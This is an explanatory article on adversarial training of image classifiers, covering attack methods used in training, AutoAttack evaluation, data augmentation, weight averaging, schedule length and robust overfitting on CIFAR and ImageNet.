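# Data augmentation and long training schedules in ImageNet adversarial training

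## How adversarial training works, and where augmentation and schedule enter

Adversarial training is a method of making image classifiers resistant to deliberate interference. A neural network that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel it after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice, and anyone with the network's weights can compute such a change directly. During training, the method computes a harmful change for each image and fits the network to the altered image with its correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method its present form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and named driverless cars, face recognition and malware detection as applications where the weakness matters. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, still counted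 adversarial training among the few defences that nobody had broken.

Practitioners also have to choose how to randomly alter the training images (data augmentation) and how many times to run through the training set. Ordinary training of modern networks on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, uses heavy augmentation and often 300 runs through the data. Researchers have disagreed about whether adversarial training should do the same. Most of the early work used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of 32×32 images, but its findings did not carry over cleanly to ImageNet, and the ImageNet studies then contradicted one another.

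### The objective and one training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its label and δ is the perturbation, or change, to its pixels. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. The inner maximization finds the allowed perturbation that produces the highest loss on one image. The outer minimization finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

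The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255 lets a value of 100 change to between 96 and 104, and the usual CIFAR radius of 8/255 lets it change to between 92 and 108. The limit applies to each value separately, so all 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image may change at once.

A training step begins with augmentation: the training code takes a batch of images and crops, flips or otherwise alters each one at random. The attack comes next, and works on the augmented image. The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel value by the full radius in whichever direction raises the loss:

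$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α. In the form that Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, give, it starts from a random perturbation within the radius and repeats

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{(k)},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

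where the projection pulls any component that has left the range from −ε to ε back to its edge. The number of repetitions is the number of attack steps. Mądry and colleagues used seven on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where each step is far more expensive, studies mostly use between one and three. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained most of their models with one step from a random start; Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, used two steps of APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size.

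Mądry and colleagues found that one-step training with FGSM at large radii can make a network overfit to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces, leaving it defenceless against PGD. At small radii, the loss is often close enough to linear around the image that FGSM and PGD produce similar perturbations. This is consistent with results on ImageNet, where Debenedetti and colleagues could train their smaller transformers with a single step at 4/255 but saw the same overfitting at 8/255 and switched to two steps.

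The step ends with the optimiser computing the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image, this time with respect to the weights, and updating the weights to lower that loss. It isn't obvious that this reduces the worst-case loss, since the perturbation itself depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, which says that the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, which are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the support is empirical. The adversarial loss fell steadily in their runs, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, the final losses lay close together, with no outliers. Gradient methods therefore seldom find a much worse perturbation, though one could still exist.

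Because augmentation comes first, ε measures distance from the augmented image. A crop or colour shift can therefore change pixel values by far more than 4/255 without counting towards ε. Augmentation determines which images the attack starts from, and the attack determines how hard the training examples near each one are. Each epoch applies a new augmentation and computes a new perturbation, so a longer schedule trains the model on more crops and perturbations of the same photograph.

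### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. In experiments by Debenedetti and colleagues, three transformers of increasing size reached 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% clean accuracy with ordinary training, and 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76% with adversarial training.

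Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, while clean accuracy is just the share of unmodified images classified correctly. One CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A weak or badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and for years researchers chose their own attacks.

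Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to end this. It is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are forms of APGD, which starts with a large step and halves it when progress stalls. The first maximises cross-entropy. The second steers the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are all scaled up. Cross-entropy lacks this property, so its gradients can round to zero when a network is extremely confident, and a model may then look robust only because the attack has no gradient to follow. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. These three are white-box attacks, meaning they use the network's gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs and searches at random with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image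 counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly to begin with and all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured lower robust accuracy than published in all but two cases, with reductions of more than 10% for 13 models.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. For ImageNet it uses a fixed set of 5,000 validation images, and both Debenedetti and colleagues and Singh and colleagues report their main results on these images. When robust accuracy is near 50%, sampling error on 5,000 images is about ±1.4 percentage points at the 95% level. Comparing two models on the same images is somewhat more precise, but a half-point gap is still weak evidence. Smaller experiments often save time by running only one of AutoAttack's four attacks.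 Singh and colleagues report a difference of one or two points between their shortened targeted APGD and the full ensemble, so results from the two tests should not be ranked together.

### Augmentation, label smoothing and weight averaging

Light augmentation consists of random resized crop, horizontal flip and colour jitter. The crop takes a rectangle of random size and shape from the image and rescales it to 224×224 pixels, the flip mirrors about half the images, and the jitter shifts brightness and colour. Heavy augmentation adds some or all of four other methods, two of which change only the image.

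RandAugment picks transformations, such as rotation or a change of brightness, from a list with equal probability and applies them at a preset strength. Unlike older automatic methods, it doesn't need a separate search for a good combination. Random Erasing fills a randomly chosen region of the image with zeros or with noise that has the dataset's mean and spread. Singh and colleagues apply two RandAugment transformations in a row and use Random Erasing with probability 0.25.

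MixUp and CutMix combine two training images and change the label as well. Write y₁ and y₂ for the two labels as vectors, with a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and λ for a random weight between 0 and 1. MixUp blends the images like a double exposure:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2$$

CutMix pastes a rectangle from the second image onto the first:

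$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_1 + (1-M)\odot x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2$$

The mask M is 0 inside a randomly placed box and 1 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. For an image of height H and width W, the box has sides H√(1−λ) and W√(1−λ), so it covers a fraction 1−λ of the area, which is also the second label's weight. With λ = 0.7 and a 224×224 image, the box is about 123 pixels on a side and fills 30% of the image (less if it extends past the edge). CutMix copies each pixel unchanged from one of the two photographs, whereas MixUp takes a weighted average of both at every pixel.

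Label smoothing alters the target without touching the image. It moves a small part s of the target probability from the true class to all K classes equally:

$$t = (1-s)\,y + \frac{s}{K}$$

With a hard label, cross-entropy keeps falling as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1, so training pushes the outputs to become ever more extreme. Smoothing the label removes this pressure, because the loss is then lowest at a probability below 1.

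Weight averaging works on the network itself. The usual form is an exponential moving average (EMA), a second copy θ′ of the weights that follows the first at each training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Training continues on θ, and evaluation uses θ′. The average reaches back roughly 1/(1−τ) steps, where τ is the decay rate. Rebuffi and colleagues use 0.999, or about 1,000 steps. Singh and colleagues give 0.9999 in one place and 0.999 in another. At their batch size of 1,392 for small models, 0.999 averages over about one epoch of ImageNet and 0.9999 over about eleven. The averaging adds no passes through the network. It matters for augmentation because it reduces but does not eliminate robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training while robust training accuracy still rises.

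### What the attack maximises under a mixed label

Suppose MixUp combines a photograph of a cat with one of a dog at λ = 0.7, with label smoothing of 0.1 over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Smoothing first turns each label into 0.9001 for its own class (0.9 plus a thousandth of 0.1) and 0.0001 for every other. Mixing then gives:

- cat: 0.7 × 0.9001 + 0.3 × 0.0001 = 0.6301
- dog: 0.3 × 0.9001 + 0.7 × 0.0001 = 0.2701
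- each of the other 998 classes: 0.0001

These add up to 1. If the attack uses the same loss as the weight update, as the min-max objective requires, it now maximises

$$-0.6301\log p_{\text{cat}} \;-\; 0.2701\log p_{\text{dog}} \;-\; 0.0001\sum_{\text{others}}\log p_k$$

where each p is the network's predicted probability for the blended and perturbed image. With a hard label of "cat", only one thing raises the loss, and that is to lower the probability of "cat". With the mixed target the loss is lowest when the prediction matches the target exactly, and it rises with a departure in any direction. A perturbation that made the network almost certain of "cat" would count as a successful attack, since it would drive the dog's probability towards zero.

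Even a perfect match to this target leaves a loss of about 1.56 (in natural logarithms), so training losses under heavy and light augmentation cannot be compared directly. The perturbations used in training also differ in kind from those used in testing, where AutoAttack perturbs an unmixed image with a single correct label. Only experiments can show whether this mismatch is harmful or provides useful regularisation. An implementation may depart from the objective and attack only the dominant label, which restores the earlier, simpler behaviour.

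### Schedule and cost

An epoch is one run through the training set. Within it the optimiser takes many steps, and the learning rate sets their size. Large steps at the very start can wreck a freshly initialised network, so most recipes use a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak over the first epochs. After that it commonly follows half a cosine wave down:

$$\eta(u) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\,(1+\cos \pi u)$$

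with u running from 0 at the peak to 1 at the end. The curve leaves the peak slowly, drops fastest in the middle and flattens out again near the bottom. Debenedetti and colleagues train for 110 epochs, with ten of warm-up, a peak of 0.0005 for a batch of 512 images, and a floor of 0.00005. Singh and colleagues go up to 0.001, which they reach at epoch 10 in runs of 50 or 100 epochs and at epoch 20 in runs of 250 or 300.

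The length of the schedule therefore changes more than the number of images processed. A 300-epoch run stretches the whole learning-rate curve of a 50-epoch run instead of adding 250 epochs to the end, so the network spends several times as long at both high and low learning rates.

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which discourages solutions that depend on very large weights. In AdamW, the optimiser used in both of these ImageNet studies, the weights shrink by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay setting. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.05, each step multiplies the weights by 0.99995 before applying the gradient. Weight decay and augmentation are both forms of regularisation, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which one caused the result.

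Comparing schedules fairly also requires a measure of cost, because an adversarial epoch is dearer than an ordinary one. Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network to obtain the pixel gradient. The weight update needs one more such pair. Counting a pair as one pass, an image costs (attack steps + 1) passes per epoch, and over the whole of training

$$\text{passes per image} = \text{epochs} \times (\text{attack steps} + 1)$$

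Singh and colleagues use this count to compare their runs with earlier ones. Debenedetti and colleagues trained for 110 epochs with one attack step, which takes 110 × 2 = 220 passes per image. Singh and colleagues trained for 300 epochs with two attack steps, which takes 300 × 3 = 900 passes, about four times as many. Ordinary training has no attack steps, so 300 epochs take 300 passes.

The measure is rough because it doesn't account for the size of the network, which can change the compute needed for a pass fourfold. It also leaves out any earlier training, so a run that starts from a network already trained on unaltered images (clean initialisation) still counts from zero.

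### The networks and their standard recipe

Four families of network recur in the ImageNet experiments. A ResNet is a convolutional network. It slides small filters across the image, so each value it computes depends at first on a small neighbourhood, and it adds each block's input to its output, which makes deep stacks trainable. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, typically 16×16 pixels (196 patches at the usual resolution), and relates them all to one another through attention, a learned weighting of how much each patch contributes to the next layer's description of the others. XCiT is a transformer that applies attention across feature channels instead of patches, so its computation grows linearly with the number of patches. It also adds small convolutions to pass information between neighbouring patches. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network descended from ResNet that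 borrows design features from transformers.

The small models (ResNet-50, ViT-S, XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt-T) have between 22 and 29 million parameters, and the large ones (ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B) have just under 90 million. Size matters more in adversarial training than in standard training. In early experiments by Mądry and colleagues, low-capacity networks that could learn the ordinary task collapsed under PGD training and predicted the same class for every image.

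ViTs came with their own training recipe. Convolutions have built-in assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Attention treats the patches as an unordered set, so the network has to learn even their positions from data. The first ViTs compensated for the missing assumptions with enormous training sets. Touvron and colleagues, who introduced DeiT, a ViT trained on ImageNet alone, and Steiner and colleagues both found that heavy augmentation and strong regularisation could replace much of that data. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, this cuts the data needed for the same performance by a factor of ten.

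Later architectures, including XCiT and ConvNeXt, inherited DeiT's settings. These settings, which Debenedetti and colleagues call the canonical recipe, combine MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing with a weight decay of 0.05. They also measured the recipe's effect in ordinary training by comparing it with light augmentation, used in three of four cases with a weight decay of 0.5.

| Network, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, canonical recipe | Clean accuracy, light augmentation | Weight decay with light augmentation |
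|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 80.53% | 78.96% | 0.5 |
| DeiT-S | 74.61% | 73.38% | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 79.87% | 77.70% | 0.5 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 76.84% | 75.74% | 0.05 |

PoolFormer, a transformer variant that replaces attention with simple averaging, gives the cleanest comparison because its weight decay stayed the same. Heavy augmentation improved it by 1.1 points. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had the largest gain in the table, 2.2 points. Augmentation therefore can't help only by making up for a lack of built-in assumptions about images, though that lack may be why transformers first needed heavy augmentation.

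## 2020 to 2023: robust overfitting on CIFAR and the changing verdict on augmentation

In ordinary deep learning, people usually train for as long as they can, because longer training seldom lowers accuracy on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it can lower robust accuracy in adversarial training. They trained a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with many more channels per layer, for 200 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They used a radius of 8/255 and a ten-step PGD attack, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Soon after the first cut, robust accuracy on test images against ten-step PGD jumped to 56.8%. It then fell, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

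Clean accuracy was 86.1% at the most robust checkpoint and 86.6% at the end of training, so it did not reveal the loss of robustness. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy likewise fell from 28.1% to 21.4% while clean accuracy rose from 52.7% to 54.1%. On SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers, robust accuracy fell from 61.0% to 54.4%, and the decline began before the learning rate first dropped. Rice and colleagues attributed the early decline to the lower initial learning rate they used for that run. They also saw robust accuracy fall on ImageNet when they continued training other people's networks.

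The overfitting to FGSM that Mądry and colleagues described appears on the training images, so a quick PGD check on a training batch can detect it, but detecting robust overfitting requires held-out data.

Because robust overfitting began near the learning-rate drop, Rice and colleagues tried gentler schedules: a linear decline, a cosine, a staircase of small drops over 500 epochs, and a cyclic schedule that rises and then falls. All of them overfitted, and each had a lower peak robust accuracy than the schedule with one sudden drop. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding overfitting, since its best checkpoint arrived near the end of training, but extending it to 300 epochs lowered both its best and its final robust accuracy. Short runs could avoid the decline. With FGSM as the training attack, a 50-epoch run on a cyclic schedule ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, about the same as the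 best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (46.3%). A well-chosen short schedule thus works about as well as stopping a long one early, and anyone comparing two schedules has to report whether the results come from the best checkpoint or the last.

### Early stopping against augmentation

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that does best on held-out images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for this and used a smaller network, a ResNet-18. The checkpoint they chose had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% of the best checkpoint in the run. They then tuned and compared several other remedies for overfitting, including augmentations such as Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image.

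| Remedy, CIFAR-10 | Best robust accuracy (PGD) | Final robust accuracy (PGD) | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% | 81.8% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% | 84.1% |
| Tuned weight decay | 53.6% | 44.8% | 84.3% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 83.2% |
| MixUp | 53.7% | 50.9% | 76.7% |
| 500,000 extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% | 77.0% |

(The final figure for weight decay is uncertain. Rice and colleagues give 44.8% in the main text and 48.6% in the appendix, though the appendix's own figure for the drop, 8.8 points, matches 44.8% after rounding.)

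Cutout slowed the decline in robust accuracy but did not raise the peak. MixUp's best checkpoint was 0.4 points above plain early stopping, well within the sampling error of about one point on 10,000 test images, and its final clean accuracy was about five points lower. MixUp reduced robust overfitting to some extent, since its learning curves were noisy but kept improving through training, but it settled at a lower level. Only the extra images, which an ordinary classifier had labelled, clearly beat early stopping. Even then, robust accuracy swung by almost ten points between epochs, so the choice of checkpoint still mattered.

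A larger network didn't prevent robust overfitting either. Doubling the width of the Wide ResNet raised the best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and the final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%, so the drop from best to final shrank only from 8.2 points to 7.0.

Early stopping also cast doubt on several years of apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, the best known of the newer methods, minimizes cross-entropy on the unperturbed image plus a penalty on the difference between the predictions before and after perturbation. Its published robust accuracy was 56.6% against a 20-step PGD attack. Plain adversarial training reached 57.7% on the same test with the same architecture once Rice and colleagues picked its best checkpoint. But TRADES led by 51.91% to 50.80% when *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues,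 2020) compared the two methods using early stopping for both and stronger attacks.

### Label smoothing, longer schedules and averaged weights

Small differences in training settings could matter more than the methods being compared. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) listed the settings of 21 earlier CIFAR-10 studies and found schedules from 30 to 300 epochs and weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005. It then varied such settings one at a time. Raising weight decay across that range increased a Wide ResNet's robust accuracy from 46.43% to 52.19%, while clean accuracy barely changed (85.87% to 86.07%). Robust overfitting also began sooner at the lower values. An augmentation study that doesn't tune weight decay can therefore miss an effect larger than the one it is trying to measure.

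Label smoothing mattered much less. Pang and colleagues found that ResNet-18's robust accuracy rose from 48.51% without smoothing to 49.24% at a smoothing of 0.3, then fell to 48.83% at 0.4. Their Wide ResNet peaked at 53.00% with 0.2, up from 52.19%. Gowal and colleagues found no consistent trend, with 50.80% without smoothing, 50.26% at 0.1 and 51.25% at 0.2. They also trained the unsmoothed baseline ten times and got a spread of 0.23 points, so some of this variation is probably noise. Both groups reported the best checkpoint, so these results don't show whether smoothing reduces the later fall in robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues also tried raising ε gradually from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs, which changed robust accuracy by less than half a point.

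Gowal and colleagues tested different schedule lengths, with and without 500,000 extra images labelled by a classifier. They measured robust accuracy with the MultiTargeted attack and the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. On the models they also checked with full AutoAttack, the results differed by no more than about 0.1 points.

| Epochs | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, with extra images |
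|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.25% | not tested |
| 100 | 49.89% | 53.20% |
| 200 | 50.80% | 57.37% |
| 400 | 50.16% | 58.41% |
| 800 | not tested | 56.98% |

Every run used early stopping, so the declines at 400 and 800 epochs can't come simply from keeping a bad final checkpoint. In the right-hand column, only half of the 50,000 images in each epoch are from CIFAR-10, so a 400-epoch run shows each CIFAR-10 image about 200 times and each extra image about 20 times. Both columns therefore peak at around 200 views of each original image and decline at around 400, even though the best number of epochs seems to double with extra data. This fits the idea that repeating the same images causes the decline, but the tested lengths are too far apart for it to be strong evidence.

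Adding attack steps was a better use of compute than adding epochs. Increasing the attack steps from 10 to 16 at 200 epochs raised robust accuracy to 51.31%, with a total of 3,400 passes per image. Training for 400 epochs with 10 steps took 4,400 passes and lowered robust accuracy. Using two attack steps, which is closer to ImageNet practice, gave 47.75%.

Weight averaging, by contrast, improved robustness and added almost no computation. At the best decay rate, 0.9975, it raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 52.31%. The averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the choice of checkpoint mattered less. Gowal and colleagues combined averaging with TRADES, a smoother activation function and a Wide ResNet of 267 million parameters, and reached 57.20% under AutoAttack, then the record for training on CIFAR-10 alone.

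They also tested augmentation, but without averaging. RandAugment at its default settings cut robust accuracy from 50.80% to 47.37%. AutoAugment, which applies a policy found by automated search, gave 50.37%, and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of one image, gave 50.12%. Colour jitter, which is part of light augmentation on ImageNet, also hurt at high strength. A variant that occasionally turned images grey reached 51.49% without jitter and 49.51% with the strongest jitter. At the end of 2020, the CIFAR evidence favoured crops and flips, about 200 epochs and early stopping.

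### Why averaging made augmentation useful

Rebuffi and colleagues overturned part of this within a year by testing augmentation and weight averaging together. They trained with TRADES for 400 epochs, twice as long as had worked well for Gowal and colleagues, and compared methods on a Wide ResNet with 36 million parameters. Their baseline was pad-and-crop, the usual CIFAR augmentation, which adds a four-pixel border and cuts out a random 32×32 window. With weight averaging, pad-and-crop reached 54.44% robust accuracy on the same strong attacks that Gowal and colleagues had used. Compared with that baseline, MixUp gained 0.91 points and CutMix gained 3.06, reaching 57.50%.

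Without averaging, CutMix lost its advantage over pad-and-crop. Pad-and-crop reached 53.66%, while the results for pairs of CutMix networks imply about 52.5% for a single one. Anyone who tested CutMix without averaging would have dropped it, as earlier groups had in effect done with MixUp and Cutout.

Rebuffi and colleagues explained the difference by treating weight averaging as an ensemble that takes little compute. An ensemble combines several networks' predictions, and it works best when the networks are about equally good but make different mistakes. Under pad-and-crop, robust accuracy falls after the learning-rate drop, so a long average includes progressively worse versions of the network. Under CutMix, robust accuracy stays flat, so the average includes many equally good versions. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three checkpoints from one CutMix run and found that, across the 10,000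 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. They also averaged the predictions of two CutMix networks from separate runs, and the pair reached 56.35%, 3.82 points above a single network.

Varying the decay rate tests this more directly. A higher rate averages over more training steps. With CutMix, a longer average was always better within the range they tried. With pad-and-crop, the best rate was 0.9925, which averages over about 130 steps, or a little more than one epoch at their batch size of 512. Higher rates did worse because the average included too many degraded checkpoints.

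Rebuffi and colleagues' explanation assumes that predictions change linearly with the weights over the relevant range. Otherwise, averaging weights is not equivalent to averaging predictions. One of their results also fits poorly with the claim that averaging helps most when robust overfitting is mild. Without augmentation, where overfitting should be worst, averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%, a larger gain than with CutMix. Averaging evidently does more than combine equally good checkpoints. It even improved a network that had trained with 500,000 extra images and showed no robust overfitting.

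### Augmenting before the attack, and CutMix against MixUp

Attacking after augmentation ensures that the network trains on a full-strength perturbation computed for the image it receives. If the attack came first and changed a pixel by 8/255, using MixUp to blend the attacked image, at a weight of 0.7, with an unperturbed one would shrink the change to 5.6/255. The perturbation would also no longer point in the most harmful direction, because the attack computed it for a different image. CutMix would paste clean pixels over part of the perturbation, and an increase in contrast could stretch it past the permitted radius.

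TRADES also avoids the question of how an attack should treat a mixed label, because its attack does not use labels. The attack looks for the perturbation that moves the network's prediction furthest from its prediction on the unperturbed image. The success of CutMix under TRADES therefore does not show how well CutMix works when the attack uses the mixed label.

CutMix and MixUp did best at quite different strengths. MixUp draws its blending weight from a distribution with a parameter α, and larger values produce more even blends. Robust accuracy fell as α rose, and the best result with averaging came at 0.2, where most blends look almost like one of the original photographs. Low values of α let robust overfitting return, and high values left the network unable to fit the training images. Rice and colleagues had chosen 1.4, but they judged the end of training without averaging, where suppressing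 robust overfitting matters more. CutMix did best with a patch 20 pixels wide, which covers 39% of a CIFAR image.

Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that MixUp does worse because blending disturbs edges and textures everywhere, while pasting a patch leaves them intact except along its border. Adversarial training already makes images hard to fit, and MixUp may make them too hard. In support, they found that some of RandAugment's operations, such as inverting the colours or reducing the number of colour levels, lowered robustness. Three other patch-based methods, including Cutout, also beat MixUp. Preserving detail can't be enough on its own, though, since Cutout preserves it outside the blank square and still suffered from robust overfitting.

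The gains held across networks, with one complication for the smaller ones.

| Network, with weight averaging | Robust accuracy, pad-and-crop | Robust accuracy, CutMix | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.52% | 52.28% | −2.55 |
| ResNet-34 | 52.52% | 54.80% | −1.33 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers, width 10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | +1.77 |
| Wide ResNet, 34 layers, width 10 | 55.13% | 58.09% | +1.29 |
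| Wide ResNet, 34 layers, width 20 | 55.69% | 59.25% | +2.00 |
| Wide ResNet, 70 layers, width 16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | +1.23 |

The two ordinary ResNets gained 1.76 and 2.28 points of robust accuracy but lost clean accuracy. The Wide ResNets gained about three points and also improved on clean images. This is early support for the idea that augmentation suits large models, but among the Wide ResNets the gain didn't grow steadily with size. The largest gained slightly less than the smallest, despite having more than seven times the parameters. A network seems to need some minimum size to benefit this much, but further scale doesn't seem to add a steady benefit.

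### Hardness and diversity

Weight averaging turned out not to be essential. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, argued that earlier augmentations had failed because they were too hard, too uniform or both. To measure hardness they adapted a metric from *Affinity and Diversity* (2020), a study of ordinary training. They take a network M, adversarially trained without augmentation, and attack it with 50 steps of PGD on the test set twice, once on the original images and once on augmented ones:

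$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on augmented test images}}$$

If M scored 50% on the originals and 40% after a rotation, the rotation's hardness would be 1.25. The measure depends on the network, so the same rotation can be hard for one and easy for another.

Li and Spratling applied 12 transformations, most of them at seven levels of hardness, and limited diversity by fixing choices that would normally be random. Cutout, for example, always removed the same region. As hardness increased, the gap between best and final robust accuracy generally narrowed. For some transformations, a small increase in hardness improved both clean and robust accuracy. Larger increases lowered clean accuracy while robust accuracy kept rising, because the network could no longer fit every altered image but its robustness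 carried over better to new ones. When they stacked several augmentations and increased hardness further, both accuracies fell even though the gap kept narrowing. A small gap can therefore mean that the network never learned much. Li and Spratling found that the hardness at which accuracy starts to fall depends strongly on the network's capacity, which would explain why the same recipe could help a Wide ResNet and lower a ResNet-18's clean accuracy.

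They separated diversity into three kinds and tested each at roughly constant hardness. Type diversity is the number of different transformations in the pool. As the pool grew from zero to ten, both clean and robust accuracy rose and the late decline shrank, most clearly at the higher hardness levels. Spatial diversity is variety in where a transformation acts. Changing Cutout's position each time improved both accuracies at almost every strength. Strength diversity comes from drawing the strength at random around a fixed average. It raised clean accuracy for nearly all transformations, but clearly improved robust accuracy only for Cutout, rotation and a new crop called Cropshift. Greater diversity did not reduce clean accuracy, whereas greater hardness usually did.

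Cropshift cuts out a region of the image and places it at a random position on a blank background. It is part of IDBH (Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness), a four-layer scheme that applies a horizontal flip, Cropshift, one randomly chosen change of colour or shape, and Random Erasing. Without weight averaging, networks trained with IDBH finished with higher robust accuracy than the old baseline reached with early stopping, which was 48.21% under AutoAttack. No earlier augmentation in the comparison had managed this. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) lists IDBH at 50.66% for the best checkpoint and 50.00% for the last, on the harder of its two attacks. The gain is therefore probably around two points, though comparing figures across papers is rough. The method proposed in that paper ended at 51.54% with IDBH, the same as its best checkpoint,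 and weight averaging raised this to 52.30%. Averaging therefore still helped after augmentation had removed the decline, as Rebuffi and colleagues would have predicted.

Li and Spratling also found an evaluation error in another group's earlier report that AutoAugment eliminated robust overfitting and greatly improved robustness. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 48.71%, half a point above the baseline. PGD was a weak attack against networks trained with AutoAugment, which also made it unreliable for choosing the best checkpoint in Li and Spratling's own experiments. Augmentation results that rest on PGD alone, including most of those in the 2020 comparison by Rice and colleagues, therefore deserve some caution.

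*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) proposed training on one simply augmented copy of each image alongside several heavily augmented ones, so that a network of limited capacity still trains on images close to the originals. *AROID* (2023) trains a second network to choose an augmentation for each image, on the reasoning that the right hardness depends on the model and its training settings. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) used a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others, and restricted RandAugment to one transformation at a time. Only the contrast change improved robustness by itself. Solarize (which inverts bright pixels), AutoContrast and Equalize clearly did harm when used alone, but including them in the full pool helped. A damaging operation may therefore be worth including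 if it is used only occasionally, which complicates the view that an augmentation must preserve fine detail.

### Explanations of robust overfitting

None of this explains why training longer should make a network less robust. Yu and colleagues, in 2022 work that Li and Spratling summarise, traced robust overfitting to training examples whose loss had become small, rather than to hard images, which a network might fit only by memorising them. They reduced the overfitting by keeping those small losses from shrinking further. The hardness experiments are consistent with this, since harder augmentation raises the loss on images the network would otherwise have mastered and also reduces the late decline. Diversity reduced the decline even at the same hardness, but it may work in the same way, because a network that rarely sees the same version of an image twice has more trouble driving its loss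 towards zero.

Label noise may also help explain robust overfitting. A perturbation can make a cat look slightly less like a cat, to people as well as to networks, while the training label still gives "cat" a probability of 1. Late in training, the network would then have to memorise labels that overstate the evidence. Softer labels should help, and Li and Spratling cite successful remedies that take their targets from another network's predictions or from the network's own earlier ones. Uniform label smoothing, which softens every label equally, gained a point or less, but Pang and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues looked only at best checkpoints, so this result is weak evidence for or against the label noise explanation. The experiments with extra images are harder to reconcile with it. A classifier had labelled those 500,000 images, presumably with some mistakes, yet adding them removed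 the decline in the runs by Rebuffi and colleagues. IDBH also reduced the decline without changing any labels. Noisy labels may contribute to robust overfitting, but it can be prevented without correcting them.

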